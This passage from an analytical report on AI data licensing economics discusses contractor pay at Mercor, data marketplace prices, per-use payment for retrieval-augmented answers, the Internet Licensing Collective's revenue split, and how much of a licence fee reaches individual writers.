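Producers of commissioned data, unlike most, are paid before anyone knows whether the data will help. An AI lab that hires doctors, lawyers or other specialists through Mercor pays their hourly rate plus a fee for recruitment and quality control. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors earned an average of more than $85 an hour, well above the $1 to $50 that Kandpal and Raffel found for data annotation.

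This is the closest the market comes to paying for the cost of the work, but the rate still depends on demand. A radiologist earns more than someone who labels street scenes because few people can do the radiologist's work, and a lab that no longer needs radiology data will stop ordering it. The expert also gives up any claim on later income, so a lab can use an afternoon's work in every future model without paying again.

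Payments to contractors are large compared with licence fees. Mercor's revenue was running at about $450 million a year in September 2025, and the company said in October that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Even if it paid that much on only 250 working days a year, the total would be $375 million, more than seven times the annual value of News Corp's contract with OpenAI. The count of 73 deals leaves out Mercor and most similar work, so its finding that creators receive almost nothing applies to people whose existing work developers license, not to those they hire to produce new work.

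### Asking prices in data marketplaces

Many smaller datasets are on sale in public marketplaces. Azcoitia and colleagues (2023) found a median price of about $1,400 a month for subscriptions to live data and $2,200 for a one-off purchase. Prices vary widely across the 16,147 listings that Sun and colleagues collected more recently. Most one-off prices are between $10 and $10,000, most yearly subscriptions between $100 and $100,000, and most charges for a single use between 1 cent and $100.

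Sun and colleagues trained several models to predict a product's price from its listing. They removed the seller and marketplace names so that the models could not memorise each seller's or marketplace's usual prices. The best model explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the price. Its average error corresponds to a factor of about 2.2, so a typical error would put a $1,000 product at around $450 or $2,200.

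The way a seller charges was the most important factor in predicting price. This makes the 83% less impressive, because one use of a dataset naturally costs less than a year's subscription. Among products with the same type of charge, the written description mattered most. Frequent updates also helped predict the price of subscriptions and one-off purchases. Prices were easier to predict for financial data than for retail and marketing data, perhaps because sellers of financial data follow more consistent rules.

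None of these features measures what a dataset adds to a model. A well-described dataset may add little if the buyer already has the data. The most common products are financial, retail, location and marketing data, which companies often buy for analysis rather than training. Marketplace listings can help a seller set an asking price for a similar product, but they are weak evidence of what training text is worth. They also do not show how much money reached the people the records describe.

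### From training fees to payment for answers

Many recent licences pay for *retrieval-augmented generation* rather than training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot searches for current articles and writes its answer from them. For example, it would do this to answer a question about yesterday's election, because it can't rely on what it learned in training. A developer can record which articles the chatbot fetched and pay for each use.

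Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Press Gazette, which keeps a running list of news deals, reports that the British publisher Reach signed a usage-based contract with Amazon in 2026 for its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Microsoft has opened a marketplace where it promises publishers payment based on "delivered value" (TechBriefly, *PCM*, 2026). *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been quietly expanding a similar programme.

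Some buyers still pay fixed fees. In November 2026, Condé Nast became the latest large publisher to sign a multi-year contract with Meta (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Some earlier contracts combined fixed and variable payments. For example, OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith, a magazine group, at least $16 million a year plus a variable amount.

Payment per use avoids the hardest measurement problem, which is estimating how a text changed billions of parameters. The developer can instead pay based on the system's record of the pages it opened. This also moves risk from the developer to the publisher, which earns nothing if the system doesn't use its articles. News Corp, by contrast, receives a fixed fee even if nobody asks about its articles.

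Paying for material used in answers, rather than in training, favours some producers over others. It suits producers of news, product reviews and sports results because people keep asking for the latest version. A novel, an old forum post or a textbook may have contributed a great deal to a model's training but never appear in an answer. If payment for answers replaces payment for training, their authors will lose what little payment they could have hoped for.

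### How the collective that Yahoo joined divides its fee

On 12 November 2026, more than 3,000 media brands and other owners launched the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit formerly called RSL. Yahoo became its first customer, for an AI search tool called Scout (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*).

The customer pays one fee for access to everything in the collective. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that the fee is a percentage of the customer's revenue, and that the percentage rises as revenue grows. A new company therefore pays little at first. The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, would not say how much Yahoo pays.

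A publisher's share depends on how the system uses its content and whether the answer credits it. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab note, quotes an example from the rules in which a publisher whose article the system used only to check a fact might get less than one whose detailed election results appeared in the answer with a credit.

The collective has not made Yahoo's figures public, but an invented example shows how such a rule works:

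1. Scout earns $10 million, and Yahoo pays 20% of it, or $2 million.
2. The collective keeps 10% for its costs, which leaves $1.8 million.
3. Each passage that Scout displays with a credit earns three points, and each fact it checks in the background earns one.
4. All the uses together come to 1.8 million points, so a point is worth $1.

A newspaper with 3,000 displayed passages would receive $9,000. A reference site that Scout consulted 3,000 times without showing it would receive $3,000.

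This resembles payment by contribution, but it doesn't divide credit equally between interchangeable sources, as the Shapley value would. If two newspapers publish the same election results and Scout opens only one of them, that newspaper gets the full payment, although the other would have served just as well. Copying also remains a problem, since a site that rewrites another's reporting could collect the money if the search system opened the rewritten version.

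The arrangement also lets publishers bargain together. Small publishers that could never negotiate with Yahoo alone can join and receive the same terms as large ones. But the collective's power depends on whether AI companies need its members' work, and they can still approach a large publisher separately, as Meta did with Condé Nast. Yahoo, the collective's first customer, is a weak test of that power because it was already a supporter. In April 2026, WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) listed Yahoo among the publishers and creators the collective represented.

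In a forecast published on the day of the launch, Mather Economics, a firm that advises publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring in 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, as Guaglione reports. On revenue of $100 billion, that would be $15–35 billion a year. The estimate uses a model of how much training data matter to AI systems, and it shows what publishers might claim if developers could not do without them. The only customer's fee is secret, so there is no evidence yet that anyone will pay that much.

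The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, has a collective agreement with the AI company Bria that pays publishers according to how often their content is used to generate answers, Digiday reports. The Copyright Clearance Center has offered companies a collective licence to use published work in their internal AI systems since July 2024, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI*. Publishers that prefer to negotiate for themselves are also cooperating. The *New York Times* has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

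### How much reaches the individual producer

A licence fee can shrink twice on its way to a writer. Collecting societies deduct their costs, which according to News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) can be between 5% and 30%. The publisher then decides, or has already agreed by contract, how much to pass on. The table follows $100 from an AI company to the writers under different terms:

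| | Left after the collective's costs | Writers' share | Writers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low costs, HarperCollins split | $95 | 50% | $47.50 |
| Medium costs, *Le Monde* split | $90 | 25% | $22.50 |
| High costs, no agreement | $70 | 0% | $0 |

The Yahoo arrangement's published terms don't set the writers' share, so a publisher that owns its articles outright can keep the whole payment. Licences for training have the same problem. According to a paper described in Rijo (2026), *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, European licensing pays the rights holder, who is often not the author. The paper considers levies and residual rights as alternatives. A residual right would entitle authors to some payment even after they had signed over their copyright.

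People who post online would earn little even from a generous split. If Reddit gave its contributors half of the $60 million a year it receives from Google, split equally among 50 million people, each would get 60 cents a year. Paying according to how much each person's posts are used would give a few prolific writers more, but most people would get less than 60 cents. Reddit could instead put the money into a common fund or pay its volunteer moderators.

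The people who have earned substantial sums are those who made new data to order, authors whose contracts or lawsuits gave them a claim on a whole book, and a few groups with strong unions. Their pay depended on bargaining position, legal rights or the need for new work. No developer in a deal with a public price set each producer's pay by calculating how much their data improved its model.

### What companies would have to disclose

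Most of the uncertainty comes from secrecy. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes confidential agreements between large AI companies and large publishers as the most visible part of the market. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but not to disclose what they paid for it.

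A useful record of a licence would separate cash from credits and other benefits, and give the yearly fee, the length of the contract and the number of works. It would also show whether the fee covers training, use in AI answers, a data feed or the settlement of a lawsuit. Sellers would report how much of the money they passed on and how many people received it. Anyone could then calculate the share of the money that producers received, instead of only counting the deals that mention a revenue share.

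Companies may object that publishing prices would weaken their position in the next negotiation. A regulator or collecting society could instead gather the contracts in confidence and publish totals for each type of data, along with the median payment to producers. Labelling companies could likewise report hourly pay and the fee they add to it.

To find out whether prices follow contribution, researchers would also need to measure how much each source improves a model. A developer could retrain a smaller model several times, leaving out one licensed source each time, and compare the drop in performance with that source's fee. If buyers had paid high fees for sources that made little difference, the fees would more likely reflect exclusivity, legal risk or bargaining power than the data's contribution.
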